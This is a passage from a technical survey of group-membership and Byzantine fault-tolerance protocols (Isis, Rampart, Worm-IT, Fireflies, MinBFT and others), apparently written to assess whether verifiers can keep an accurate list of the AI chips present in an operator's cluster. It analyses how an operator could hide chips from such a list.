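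The traffic is heavy. In a network where each of n nodes has d neighbours, Cristian estimates that one atomic broadcast takes about nd − n + 1 messages. For 100 chips with four neighbours each, that is 301 messages per broadcast and 30,100 per check. A second protocol passes an attendance list around a ring of members, which takes 100 messages per check. It detects failures more slowly, because a member that doesn't see the list in time can't tell whether a chip has died or a message was lost, and has to start a full round of "present" broadcasts to find out.

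No protocol that meets the requirements can check a group of n members with fewer than n messages. With n − 1 messages, at least one member sends nothing during the check. If the others assume that a silent member is healthy, they will miss real failures, and if they assume it is dead, they will sometimes remove a healthy member. For the same reason, a verifier who skips some chips in a round of challenges to save effort has to guess the state of those chips.

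Cristian's guarantees assume that messages travel over several independent routes at once, with enough routes that the faulty parts, up to some fixed number F, can never block them all. If two members can't communicate, then at least one of them has failed. Designers set the time limits by measuring the network under different loads, so that delays in a working network very rarely exceed them. A program that misses its own deadline shuts itself down, which turns slowness into a crash.

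In such a network, silence is evidence of failure. In a cluster, however, the operator owns every route and can block them all at once, even if there are spare cables, so an attested chip can be silent while working perfectly.

### Why removing the suspect doesn't help

Ricciardi and Birman thought that their protocol escaped the 1985 result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which rules out guaranteed agreement when delays have no bound and one party may crash. They argued that consensus requires a stronger kind of shared knowledge than membership does, and that a group can discount members that have not crashed. Schiper recalls that others made a similar claim, that membership should be easier than consensus because the group is allowed to kill a member it wrongly suspects.

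Chandra, Hadzilacos, Toueg and Charron-Bost (1996) proved in *On the Impossibility of Group Membership* that no algorithm can solve the primary-component version of the group membership problem in an asynchronous system with crashes, even if the group may remove or kill healthy members that it wrongly suspects of having crashed.

Schiper and Toueg later gave a shorter proof that also covers groups of two. For two chips, it works like Dwork and colleagues' argument about two halves that can't communicate. Chips c1 and c2 are both alive, each requests the other's removal, and the network delays all messages between them. Each has to act as if the other were dead, so c1 installs the view {c1} and c2 installs {c2}, which leaves the group with two different next views.

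For larger groups, Schiper and Toueg show that a working membership service would solve consensus. Suppose five chips must choose between 0 and 1. Every chip that proposes 0 requests the removal of c1, and every chip that proposes 1 requests the removal of c2. Each chip then waits for the next view and decides 0 if c1 is missing or 1 if c2 is missing. The service gives every chip the same next view, so they all decide the same way. At most one chip has crashed and one has been removed, so at least three remain to decide. Fischer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee consensus in this setting, so no membership service can either.

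The proof also shows why removing or killing the suspect doesn't help. Killing a healthy chip makes the suspicion true after the fact, but the group must still agree on which chip to remove. If c4 and c5 suspect each other, removing either one would give an acceptable list, and getting every member to pick the same list is as hard as getting them to agree on 0 or 1.

Schiper and Toueg stress that the impossibility holds even for their set of unsold airline seats, so it does not depend on finding out who is alive.

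### Precise lists and failure detectors

Theorists usually describe what a system can know about failures by the quality of its failure detectors. Schiper and Ricciardi (1993), in *Virtually-Synchronous Communication Based on a Weak Failure Suspector*, suggest that "failure suspectors" would be a more accurate name. The detectors are graded by completeness, or how reliably they suspect members that have crashed, and accuracy, or how well they avoid suspecting members that haven't.

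Two grades matter here. An eventually perfect detector, written ◇P, may make any number of mistakes at first, but from some unknown time on it suspects every crashed member and no working one. A weaker grade, ◇S, also comes to suspect every crashed member, but it only has to stop suspecting one working member. It may go on wrongly suspecting all the rest. Schiper reports a proof that ◇S is the weakest detector with which an asynchronous system can solve consensus. (The algorithms also need a majority of the parties to stay up.)

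Chockler, Keidar and Vitenberg call a membership service precise if its views are eventually correct. Their definition uses a stable component, which is a set S of members that from some time on are all alive, can all reach one another, and can reach nobody else. The service is precise if every member of S installs, as its last view, a view V with V.set = S.

Their lemma is that a precise membership service is as strong as ◇P. The proof builds ◇P from the service by having each member suspect everybody who is not in its current view. Once the members of S have installed their last view, each permanently suspects exactly the members outside S, as ◇P requires. A service that was always precise in an asynchronous system would therefore provide ◇P there, which would be enough to solve consensus, but Fischer and colleagues showed that nothing can guarantee consensus in such a system.

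An accurate list therefore requires more of the network than an agreed one. Suppose 100 chips keep a list of themselves, and the network keeps delaying a few dozen of them so erratically that the others repeatedly suspect them by mistake. The chips can still agree on a list, though not necessarily a correct one, if at least 51 stay up and there is one working chip that all the others eventually trust.

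Even a precise membership service, which is too strong to build in an asynchronous system, would leave out a chip that the operator wants to hide. Suppose the operator cuts off c100 permanently and leaves the other 99 chips alone. Those 99 are alive, connected to one another and unable to reach anyone else, so they form a stable component, and the service will give them a last view without c100. That view is precise because it lists the members that can communicate with one another, but a complete presence list would have to include every chip in the cluster.

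### Attempts to repair the specification

One response to the impossibility results was to weaken the specification of group membership, but a specification can easily become too weak. In *On the Formal Specification of Group Membership Services*, Anceaume and colleagues examined the two most cited formal specifications. One had flaws in its formalism and allowed undesirable behaviour, and useless protocols could satisfy the other. Schiper notes that the 1991 specification by Ricciardi and Birman turned out to be flawed, and in 2003 considered none of the published specifications satisfactory.

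The 2001 survey requires views to be precise only in runs where the failure detectors behave like ◇P. This avoids the impossibility, since precision is not required when the network misbehaves. Schiper was not convinced and thought the condition looked like a requirement to detect a stable fact about the network. Schiper also found it unclear whether partitionable membership was an agreement problem at all.

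Franceschetti and Bruck (2001), in *A group membership algorithm with a practical specification*, give an algorithm for a weaker specification that they argue is still not trivial. Members have to keep a consistent history in their sequences of views, which lets programs put failures and recoveries in order. For example, if one chip's history shows that c5 left before c6 joined, another chip's history should not show the reverse. Such a history would help a verifier work out whether two chips could have worked on the same job, but the members' histories can be consistent even if they all omit the same chip.

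The proposal that bears most directly on presence lists comes from Schiper and Toueg, who leave the reasons for removing a member out of the specification altogether. An application might ask to remove a computer because it seems to have failed or because its security clearance has been revoked, and the service handles both requests in the same way. A group of 2f + 1 servers, of which up to f may crash, puts the requests in order and issues the views. Five servers outside the group could keep the list for a cluster of any size and survive two crashes among themselves. They still can't guarantee progress if delays have no bound, but randomness or failure detectors can get them past that, as with any other consensus problem. (Servers that lie call for different protocols.)

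This division also allows two different timeouts. If a group wrongly suspects a member, it has to remove that member and later bring it back up to date, so typical systems wait tens of seconds before suspecting one. If the servers that keep the list wrongly suspect one another, another server takes over as coordinator and nobody leaves the list. Schiper and Toueg suggest that this second timeout can therefore be shorter by orders of magnitude. For attestation, that means a long timeout for chips and a much shorter one among whoever keeps the list.

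### Silence in an honest cluster

Large clusters often lose members even when nobody is hiding anything. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Network switches and cables accounted for 35 of the interruptions, and the chips behind the faulty equipment may have been healthy.

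In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied eleven months of data from two Meta research clusters. Each server had eight A100s, an older GPU. One cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other had 2.34. They projected from the higher rate that a job on 131,072 GPUs would have a failure about every 14 minutes.

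A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers, of which about 81 would fail each day at the higher of these rates and about 29 at the lower. If a repair takes one day and all eight chips in the server are silent meanwhile, around 650 chips are missing at any moment at the higher rate and around 230 at the lower. A verifier who counts 650 silent chips could be looking at an honest cluster with the higher failure rate, or at a cluster with the lower rate whose operator is hiding about 400 chips. Both rates come from the same company, so the verifier has no obvious baseline for judging another operator's cluster. The repair time matters just as much, and the verifier would have to take the operator's word for it.

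### A network with an interest in the result

Chockler, Keidar and Vitenberg explain that group communication works in practice, despite the impossibility results, because real networks "rarely behave as vicious adversaries". The proofs assume a scheduler that always delays exactly the message that would have let the members agree. Ordinary congestion doesn't target messages in this way, so sooner or later there is a quiet period long enough for agreement. A cluster's operator can act like that scheduler, because it can read traffic patterns and hold back particular messages for as long as it likes.

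It probably has little reason to act like the scheduler, though. If it prevented agreement forever, the verifiers would notice that they had no list. It is much easier to block one chip completely and let everything else run normally. The remaining chips suspect the missing one, the protocol removes it, and every party installs the same new view on time. The impossibility theorems don't describe this attack because the agreement protocol succeeds, so a better agreement protocol wouldn't prevent it.

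The parties can agree to count a chip as absent for a period if no valid answer from it arrives by a deadline. With a protocol to settle which answers arrived in time, they will all have the same list of chips that answered, and every chip on it will have been present. This rule makes absence a matter of definition, as Ricciardi and Birman did with failure when they defined a correct member as one that nobody has perceived to have failed.

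The rule can't show why a chip was silent. Keeping successive views at least shows which chips to ask about, such as c5 if it is in view 7 but missing from view 8. If c5 answers again later, it wasn't permanently broken, but its server may have been restarting, its link may have been congested, or it may have been busy with undeclared work. If it never answers, it may be dead, sold or permanently blocked. A dead chip can't sign a statement that it is dead, so an honest operator has only paperwork and the broken hardware as proof. In the 100,000-chip example, checking that proof in person would mean examining between 29 and 81 servers every day.

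## Membership when some members are malicious, 1994 to 2015

Isis assumed that members might crash or fall behind but would not lie. Under its rules, a single report that chip c5 has failed is enough to start c5's removal, so one lying member could do a lot of damage. From 1994, researchers built membership services that still work when some members are malicious, provided there are not too many.

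### Removal by more than a third

Michael Reiter built the first group membership service to tolerate malicious members at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It was part of Rampart, a toolkit for building services such as key distribution and secure audit. *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter 1994) allows at most ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ corrupt members in a view of n, or 33 out of 100. In a view of 100, if 34 honest members keep asking for a member's removal, the group eventually removes that member.

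A removal goes through a manager, a member that coordinates changes to the list:

1. Each member that suspects c5 signs a request to remove it and sends the request to the manager.
2. When the manager has enough requests, it suggests a new view without c5. The signatures prove that the manager didn't invent the requests.
3. The members reply, and after a second round of messages and replies the manager commits the new view.

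Accounts differ on how many requests Rampart's manager needs. Subraveti, Tanaraksiritavorn and Mishra, in *Flexible Intrusion Tolerant Group Membership Protocol*, say a third of the members, while Correia, Neves and colleagues (2007), in *Worm-IT*, say a majority. With 100 members, 34 requests guarantee that at least one came from an honest member. Correia and colleagues count 6(n − 1) messages for a change of view, or 594 for 100 members. Rampart handles one removal at a time, so removing eight chips silenced by a server failure would take eight changes of view.

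Rampart also has to stop malicious members from sending conflicting messages to different members. A sender first distributes a hash of its message. Each member signs and returns the hash, but signs for only one message in each numbered slot. The sender must collect signatures from 67 of the 100 members before anyone accepts the message. Any two sets of 67 signers have an honest member in common, as in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, so the group can't accept two conflicting messages.

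These counts use the current membership, so the limit on corrupt members applies separately to each view. A view of 100 can contain 33 corrupt members, but a view of 99 can contain only 32. Reiter (1996), in *A secure group membership protocol*, includes crashed members in the same limit, so a burnt-out chip counts towards it until the group removes the chip.

New members can also interfere with a removal. Suppose 34 honest members of a group of 100 want to remove c5, and ten chips join before they succeed. The group now has 110 members and the threshold is 37, so 34 requests are no longer enough. Rampart therefore admits nobody to a view until an honest member has allowed additions, and honest members don't allow them while they are still installing that view.

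Rampart treats an unresponsive member as corrupt and removes it. Reiter thought this eliminated the theoretical barrier to agreement, but the 1996 impossibility proof by Chandra and colleagues also applies to groups that remove suspected members, so in practice Rampart relies on timeouts.

### Fewer signatures with SecureRing

Signatures slowed Rampart more than anything else did. In *Secure Multicast Protocols for Group Communication*, Moser and Melliar-Smith (2001) measured 7.4 milliseconds to sign a message and 1.5 to verify a signature on a workstation of the time, with keys that were short even then. At that speed, a member of a 100-member Rampart group would spend a tenth of a second checking the 67 signatures on each message.

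Their own system, SecureRing, passes a token around a ring of members, and only the member holding the token may send messages. The holder puts hashes of its messages in the token and signs it, so one signature covers several messages. If a malicious member sends two versions of a message or alters the token, the others can detect it from the hashes. Four workstations managed about 900 messages a second, each of 1,000 bytes. But every member must wait its turn, and with 100 members the signing alone would take 0.74 seconds per trip around the ring.

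SecureRing also keeps a set of suspected malicious members and can remove several of them in one change. To ensure that a membership change finishes, it removes any member that fails to reach agreement within a fixed time, whether that member is malicious and refusing to cooperate or honest but slow.

### Getting honest members evicted

Both systems depend on one member at a time, the manager or sequencer in Rampart and the token holder in SecureRing. If that member stops doing its job, the others have to notice and remove it. Correia and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to choose a good timeout. If the timeout is long, a crash stalls the group for a long time. If it is short, an attacker can delay an honest member's messages until the group removes that member. Each such removal raises the malicious share of the group without the attacker having to corrupt anyone else.

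Suppose 25 of 100 members are malicious. The limit is 33, so the group is safe. The attacker then delays honest members one after another until the group has evicted 25 of them. The group now has 75 members and a limit of ⌊74/3⌋ = 24, which the 25 malicious members exceed.

The malicious members can also help with the evictions. If removing a member of the original group takes 34 requests, they can supply 25, so the attacker has to make only nine honest members suspect the target. When 76 members are left, the threshold is 26, and one mistaken honest member is enough. When 75 are left, the threshold is 25, and the malicious members can remove anyone without delaying any messages.

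If m of n members are malicious, the group exceeds its limit on malicious members once n − 3m honest members have been evicted. With 10 malicious members out of 100, the attacker must get 70 honest members evicted, but with 30 malicious members, 10 evictions are enough. Evicted members can ask to rejoin, so the attacker must also keep them out, for example by continuing to delay them.

Reiter knew of this weakness. Rampart is meant to let corrupt members get honest ones removed only by attacking the network until the honest ones appear unreachable. An attacker on the open internet might have trouble keeping that up against dozens of machines, but the operator of a cluster could do it by changing the settings of a few switches.

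Subraveti and colleagues looked at the opposite risk, that a compromised member does harm before a third of the group has reported it. In their protocol, the leader can suspend a member as soon as another reports it. The others then ignore the suspended member's messages, and the leader reinstates it if too few members confirm the suspicion. A presence list could use a similar category for chips that have gone silent but nobody has yet declared absent. It would still have to accept their attestation reports, since a late report is the best evidence that the suspicion was wrong.

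A group can avoid evictions by keeping its membership fixed. Correia and colleagues note that in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, machines that suspect their leader choose another and keep the old one in the group. An attacker who delays messages can slow such a group but can't change its proportion of malicious members. A fixed group is practical for a handful of verifiers but not for a cluster, which has to replace broken chips.

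### A trusted component in every host

Correia and colleagues' Worm-IT system supports a changing membership without relying on any single member to make progress. Every host contains a small trusted component, and a private network connects these components. Hosts and the ordinary network may behave in any way, including maliciously. The designers assume that the trusted components and their private network can fail only by crashing and always finish their work within a known time. They call the combination a wormhole because it gives programs in an unreliable system occasional access to a reliable one.

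The trusted components provide an agreement service for values of at most 160 bits. A program gives its local component a value, the list of participants, and a start time. Values that arrive after the start time don't count, so a malicious participant can't stall the others by withholding its own. The components then exchange the values over the private network and give every participant the same answer, which consists of the most common value, a record of who proposed it, and a record of who proposed any value.

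In a group of 100, f is 33, and the removal of a malicious member c5 takes five steps:

1. A member that catches c5 breaking the protocol tells all the others that c5 should go.
2. A member that has received this message from f + 1 = 34 members sends it too, even if it has noticed nothing itself, because at least one of the 34 is honest.
3. A member that has received the message from 2f + 1 = 67 members adds the removal to its list of pending changes. At least 34 of those senders are honest and sent the message to everybody, so every honest member will reach step 2, and then step 3.
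4. Each member gives its trusted component a hash of its list of pending changes.
5. If at least 67 members proposed the winning hash, they install the new view. Otherwise they try again a moment later.

A member that proposed a different hash gets the right list from the others and checks it against the winning hash. The members have to send all the lists and messages over the ordinary network, and the trusted components handle only the hashes.

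A new view needs 67 matching proposals, so two halves of a divided network can't both create one. The same rule lets 34 silent members prevent any change. The trusted components remove the need to guess whether a coordinator has failed, but the group can still tolerate only 33 malicious members out of 100. The 1985 impossibility result doesn't apply, because part of the system is synchronous. The designers still have to assume that the hosts' processing delays eventually stay within a known bound, so that enough members submit their hashes on time.

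Correia and colleagues tested the system on six ordinary PCs with f set to 1. One run of the agreement service took at most 13 milliseconds. In 3.4% of the membership experiments, some machines submitted their values too late, and a few of those experiments needed a second run. Removing a stopped machine took almost twice as long as admitting a new one, because the service waits until the start time if any value is missing. A change of view in a group of n members takes n(n − 1) messages on the ordinary network, which is 9,900 for 100 members and about 100 million for 10,000.

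Worm-IT handles the eviction problem by never removing a member for being slow. Its failure detectors may report only misbehaviour they can detect with certainty, such as a message with forged contents. An administrator has to deal with members that have gone silent. Delaying an honest chip therefore doesn't remove it from the list, but a chip that has burnt out or that the operator has sold stays listed until somebody removes it. A presence list kept this way would have false entries instead of missing ones, so the verifier would still need fresh signatures to find out which members are present.

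The agreement service would suit a presence list fairly well. It gives everyone the same record of who made a proposal before the deadline, and the ordinary hosts can't alter that record afterwards. If each chip's attestation report went into the service, the verifiers would agree on which chips answered in time. But reports reach the trusted component through the host, so an operator who wants to hide a chip can stop its host from submitting its report.

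The private network would also be hard to justify in a cluster whose operator may be dishonest. Correia and colleagues suggest a short, closed network inside one institution's premises, which they think can be assumed secure, but in an AI cluster that institution is the operator. Even if nobody can forge messages on the network, the operator can unplug it, which breaks the assumption that messages arrive in time. The prototype's trusted component was a protected part of the operating system, and the designers conceded that separate hardware would be safer. An attestation engine is separate hardware, but it normally has no network of its own.

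All of these limits assume that members fail independently. Correia and colleagues say this isn't obviously true when an intelligent attacker causes the faults and all the machines may share the same weakness. They propose making the members different, with separately written software, different operating systems and different passwords. A cluster of identical chips that run the same firmware under one operator has almost none of this diversity.

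### Monitoring in random rings

Johansen, Van Renesse and colleagues (2015) write in *Fireflies* that the overhead of agreement among all members makes Rampart and SecureRing impractical for large groups. Their own system supports larger groups by giving up exact agreement. Each member still has a full list of the others, but only a few members monitor it, and members can't choose whom they monitor.

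Fireflies arranges all the members in several rings. A member's position in a ring comes from a hash of its identity and the ring's number, so the order is effectively random, but anyone can recompute it. In each ring, every member monitors the next one. With seven rings, a chip has up to seven monitors, and the others ignore an accusation from anybody else. (If a chip's monitor has crashed, the nearest live member before it in the ring takes over.)

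A monitor sends random nonces to its chip, which has to sign and return them. If several in a row go unanswered, the monitor signs an accusation and sends it to its neighbours, who pass it on until everyone has it. The accused chip can rebut it by signing a new note with a higher number, which spreads in the same way. Members treat the chip as crashed only if no rebuttal reaches them before the time runs out. In the experiments, a message was allowed two and a half minutes to reach everyone, so an accused chip had five minutes to clear itself.

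The rebuttal improves on Isis for a presence list. Delaying traffic between c5 and one of its monitors leads to an accusation, but c5's answer can still travel by other routes. The operator can get c5 off the others' lists only by blocking every route out of it for several minutes.

Malicious monitors can fail to report a crashed chip, or repeatedly accuse a healthy one to create traffic. If one live member in ten is corrupt, the probability that all seven of a chip's monitors are corrupt is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, but the probability that at least one is corrupt is 52%. A chip may therefore switch off up to three of its monitors. If no more than three are corrupt, at least one honest monitor remains, whichever ones the chip switches off.

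By the same reasoning, a larger group needs more rings. Suppose again that one live member in ten is corrupt, and the designer wants to be 99% sure that no chip has a corrupt majority among its monitors. Johansen and colleagues' formula then gives 13 rings for 100 chips and 27 for 100,000.

In simulations with up to 160 members, the honest members' lists agreed at the end of every run when 10% of members were attackers. With 20% attackers, some runs ended with honest members holding different lists, although the designers had set the system to tolerate 20% corrupt members. They explain that the 20% also has to cover honest members that fail, and members kept crashing and restarting in these simulations. A designer would therefore have to set the tolerance well above the expected share of attackers.

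The team also ran Fireflies for two days in March 2012 on 376 machines of PlanetLab, an international network of computers for research. A tenth of the machines made false accusations whenever they could, and another tenth never reported crashes. The false accusers had little effect because their targets disabled them, and they became active again only when a membership change gave them new targets. Each honest member sent less than 250 bytes a second most of the time, and around 500 when the team stopped or restarted a quarter of the machines. If this traffic grew in proportion to the number of members, it would reach about 66 kilobytes a second per chip in a cluster of 100,000, which is very little for the network of such a cluster.

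Fireflies' lists are less precise than Rampart's views. Members agree with high probability on which members have been up or down for a long time, but their lists lag behind events and may never match exactly while chips keep joining and leaving. Fireflies also doesn't handle a divided network. In one run, two machines in China lost contact with the rest and formed a separate group. An operator could divide a network this way on purpose, and a verifier who asked only the smaller group would get a list with most of the cluster missing.

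(Other designs for large groups keep agreement but confine it to small parts of the system. Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues, in *Atum*, spread faulty members evenly over many small groups, each of which hides its own faults from the rest.)

### One party with many identities

A limit on the share of malicious members is useless if one party can join as often as it likes. Suppose a group has 100 honest members, and a single computer joins 50 times under different keys. The group now has 150 members and tolerates at most 49 malicious ones, so that computer alone exceeds the limit. John Douceur described this as the Sybil attack in 2002 and showed that, without an authority to certify identities, a group can't rule it out under realistic conditions. The group knows a distant member only by its messages, and one computer can send messages under any number of names.

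Asking each member to solve a computing puzzle makes extra identities harder to create, but a party with ten times the usual computing power can pass as ten members. Johansen and colleagues list several such defences and conclude that they only slow an attacker down. Fireflies relies on a certificate authority instead, and assumes that any randomly chosen live member is corrupt with at most some fixed probability. The restriction to live members matters because, as Johansen and colleagues explain, the situation resembles a Sybil attack if most honest members have crashed and most corrupt ones are still running. An attacker can get the same result by adding false members or by silencing honest ones.

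For AI chips, the manufacturer can act as the certificate authority. An H100 has one identity key that NVIDIA has certified, so an operator can't make one chip pass as fifty unless it extracts keys from other chips. But the certificate only ties a key to a chip. It doesn't show who owns the chip or whether the owner is honest, and an operator with 100 genuine chips has 100 valid identities.

An operator who can choose which chips to install might also undermine the random rings of Fireflies. The authority in Fireflies gives each member a random identity so that members can't choose their positions in the rings. But positions depend only on public information, so an operator with thousands of certified chips could work out the rings in advance and install a combination that lets it control every monitor of a particular chip. A verifier could prevent this by choosing new random ring numbers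 after the operator declares which chips are installed.

An outsider who asks for the membership list can be deceived in a similar way. Correia and colleagues describe a newcomer who asks a malicious member for the current view and receives a list made up entirely of malicious members. They suggest getting the list from an administrator, a trusted server, or a known set of at least 3f + 1 machines of which no more than f can fail. A verifier is in the newcomer's position, and certificates would not expose a false list because they would only show that the chips on it were genuine.

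### Chips that never joined

A register of certified keys protects against invented chips but not against real chips that are missing from it. Suppose a building contains 100 registered chips and 20 unregistered ones, perhaps from a manufacturer that doesn't take part in the scheme. Even if the 100 registered chips are all honest and every message arrives on time, a membership protocol run among them produces a correct and complete list of the registered chips that omits a sixth of the chips in the building.

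None of the protocols could have done better, because they cover only their own members. In Worm-IT, a machine becomes a member by asking to join. In Fireflies, monitors watch the next member of the ring, and the rings contain only machines with certificates. A chip that never asks to join has no monitor, and no member waits for a message from it. Tolerating more faults would not help, since none of the 100 members is faulty.

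If a registered chip is silent, a verifier can see that its key is missing from the list and ask the operator where the chip is. No missing key reveals an unregistered chip, so the verifier would need evidence from outside the protocol to find it, such as an inspector's count of the machines in the building.

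## Consensus with trusted hardware inside each machine, 2007 to 2026

Dwork and colleagues' proof that 99 parties can't tolerate 33 Byzantine faults holds only if the dishonest third can equivocate. If every machine contained a small part that made equivocation impossible, fewer honest machines would be enough. Worm-IT's trusted components needed a private network between them, but from 2007 researchers designed components that each work alone inside one machine, as an attestation engine does.

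Most of this research concerns replicated services, in which several machines, called replicas, run copies of the same program. The replicas have to process the same requests in the same order so that every honest replica gives the same answers. For a presence list, a request could be "add chip c6" or "remove chip c5".

### A log that the host can't rewrite

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, proposed giving each replica a trusted log, A2M for short. The host computer can add entries to the log but can't change them. Three operations do most of the work:

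1. Append gives a new entry x the next free number k. It also computes a running hash dₖ = h(k, x, dₖ₋₁), where h is a hash function, so each hash depends on the entries before it.
2. Lookup returns a signed statement of what entry k contains.
3. End returns a signed statement of the last entry, together with a nonce from whoever asked. A host therefore can't hide its recent entries by presenting an old statement.

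The host may also skip numbers or discard old entries to save space. The log then marks those entries as skipped or forgotten, and the host can never write anything else in their place.

Chun and colleagues illustrate the problem with four replicas, r0 to r3, that run Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), so any three of them can approve a decision. The system can tolerate one fault, but here r1 and r2 are both dishonest, and the network delays messages between r0 and r3. The dishonest replicas tell r0 that request a comes first and r3 that request b does. Each honest replica then has three matching votes, including its own, and the two process different requests. With A2M, a replica accepts a vote only if it comes with a signed statement that the sender's log contains that vote at the right sequence number. Because r1's log has only one entry for that number, r1 can vote for a or b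 but not both.

One version of PBFT with these logs, run on 100 replicas, works normally with up to 33 faulty ones. With 34 to 66, it may stop, but it never gives clients contradictory answers. A second version, which also protects the replicas from one another, stays safe and live with up to 49. In tests with a software version of the log, a file server on the second version had about 4% more overhead than one on ordinary PBFT.

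The log keeps a replica's statements consistent but does not ensure that they are true. If an operator alters a host's software so that it records "c100 is absent" when c100 is present, the log will attest that false entry to everyone who asks.

Chun and colleagues also distinguish a faulty application, where an outsider has broken into an honest owner's machine, from a faulty operator, where the owner is malicious. Of the five ways they consider to build the log, three use software to isolate it from the application, which helps against an intruder but not against an owner who controls the whole machine. Only the other two, an outside service and separate tamper-resistant hardware, work against a faulty operator. An attestation engine is hardware of this kind, since the manufacturer sets it up and the operator only hosts it.

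### A counter instead of a log

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the trusted part to a key and a counter that never decreases. The component signs a message together with a counter value and never uses that value for another message. The messages can stay in ordinary memory because the host can't forge their signatures.

Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, used an even simpler counter, which goes up by exactly one each time it signs. Their protocol, MinBFT, normally works as follows:

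1. A client sends a request to all the replicas.
2. The leader's trusted component numbers the request and signs the result, which the leader sends to the others.
3. Each replica checks the number and sends everybody a matching message, which its own component has numbered and signed.
4. A replica that holds matching messages from f + 1 replicas carries out the request and replies to the client.
5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent it.

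PBFT needs an extra round of messages because the replicas first have to find out whether the leader told them all the same thing.

MinBFT needs n = 2f + 1 replicas, so three can tolerate one fault. Any two of the three can approve a request, and any two such pairs share at least one replica. In general, any two groups of f + 1 replicas must overlap, because their sizes add up to 2f + 2, one more than the number of replicas.

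The shared member may be the dishonest one. With ordinary signatures, X could tell Y that request a is number 7 and tell Z that request b is number 7. X and Y would then approve a, while X and Z approved b. X's trusted component prevents this by signing only one message with the number 7.

X could still get number 7 for a and number 8 for b, then send Z only b. Veronese and colleagues point out that unique numbers alone do not prevent this. Honest replicas also have to process each sender's messages in order, without gaps. Z has processed X's messages up to number 6, so it will not act on number 8 until it has number 7. If it receives number 7, it processes a first, as Y did. If it doesn't, it stops processing messages from X. Y and Z do not process different requests as the seventh in either case.

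The component can't force X to send messages. If X doesn't number any requests, Y and Z have to time out and replace it as leader. Dwork and colleagues showed that even crash faults require n ≥ 2f + 1 under partial synchrony, so preventing equivocation can't lower the requirement below 2f + 1.

### Why others must be able to check a forwarded message

Clement and colleagues proved in 2012 that preventing equivocation reduces the number of replicas needed only if the replicas also have transferable authentication. *RECIPE* (Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the ability to verify a message's original sender even after somebody else has forwarded it. According to its account of the 2012 result, reliable broadcast needs both properties to get from 3f + 1 replicas to 2f + 1.

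The three replicas show why. Suppose X can't send contradictory messages but can send a message to Y and nothing to Z. Y tells Z what X said. If Z can't check this, then like a lieutenant with unsigned orders, it can't tell whether X sent the message only to Y or Y invented it. If Y can forward the message with X's signature, Z can check it and accept it.

One version of MinBFT provides this without signatures, using a message authentication code, a faster kind of check that requires a secret key. Each trusted component holds its own key and those of all the other components, so any replica can have its component check a forwarded message. An outside verifier has no such component and would need the version with public-key signatures. Attestation reports already have signatures that anyone with the manufacturer's certificates can check.

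### Detecting a contradiction or preventing it

In *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023), Bessani, Correia and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a trusted component. In MinBFT, a leader can sign contradictory statements, but only with different numbers. If a leader signs statement x with number 47 and the contradictory statement y with number 55, a replica that never receives x stops after number 46. A replica that receives x but not y stops after number 54, and one that receives both has proof that the leader is faulty. But to be sure of finding a contradiction, a replica has to obtain and check all the leader's earlier messages.

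A component can instead prevent contradictions by deriving each statement's identifier from its purpose. Hybster, a 2017 protocol, builds the identifier from facts such as the sender, view, sequence position and protocol phase. The component signs only one statement for each identifier, so a replica can check a message without knowing what else the sender has signed. This requires the component to implement some of the protocol's rules.

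Both methods require the replicas to know which counter they are checking. Bessani and colleagues describe a dishonest leader that creates two counters on the same trusted component, then uses one to assign number k to request T and the other to assign k to request T′. Each counter has worked correctly, but the leader has equivocated if some replicas accept the first counter and others accept the second. In A2M, the key and the log's identifier are therefore part of the replica's identity, and everyone who checks its messages has to learn them during setup.

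### The dispute over 2f + 1 replicas

By 2023, many protocols combined trusted components with 2f + 1 replicas. Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues argued in *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (2023) that these protocols gave up too much to save replicas, and that designers should return to 3f + 1 even when trusted components are available. Bessani and colleagues, who include designers of MinBFT and Hybster, wrote their paper in reply.

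Gupta and colleagues' first objection is that a client may never get a usable answer. Suppose the dishonest leader X sends a request only to Y. X and Y are enough to approve it, so Y carries it out and replies to the client. X does not reply, and the network delays Y's messages to Z. The client needs two replies but has only one. Z times out and votes to replace X, which also takes two votes, but nothing prompts Y to join. After voting to leave the view, Z must ignore the delayed messages when they arrive. The system has approved the request, but the client has to wait at least until the replicas next synchronize their states.

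Bessani and colleagues accept that this can happen but deny that trusted components or small groups cause it. PBFT has the same weakness when clients wait for n − f matching replies, as they do with one of its optimizations. Bessani and colleagues propose that each replica that decides send the others a "decision" message with the f + 1 signed votes as proof. They calculate that this increases the number of messages by 2% when f is 10 and 5% when f is 30, if the replicas handle 500 requests at a time. For 256-byte requests, it increases bandwidth by 10% when f is 10 and 89% when f is 30, though cryptographic methods that combine signatures could reduce this.

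The problem would matter less for a presence list. A client of an ordinary service needs several replies because it can't otherwise tell whether a replica computed the result correctly. If the replicas vote on the list itself, one copy with f + 1 valid votes attached is enough, whoever delivers it. (At least one of those votes comes from an honest replica.)

Their second objection is that trusted state can be rolled back. Many of the protocols use Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected area of a processor whose code and data the operating system can't read or alter. To survive a restart, a program in SGX has to save its encrypted state on the host's disk. The host can't read or change the saved copy, but it can supply an older one, and SGX doesn't guarantee that the program receives the latest.

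With three replicas, the attack begins when X's component gives number 1 to request a, and X and Y approve it. X then restores the component to its earlier state, has it give number 1 to request b, and sends b to Z while the network delays messages between Y and Z. X and Z approve b, so the two honest replicas, Y and Z, have processed different first requests. The two signatures over the number 1 prove that something went wrong with X's component, but Y and Z see both signatures only when they compare messages later.

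Hardware that stores a counter permanently would prevent the attack. Gupta and colleagues consider the available hardware too slow, at tens of milliseconds per access. It also supports only a limited number of writes.

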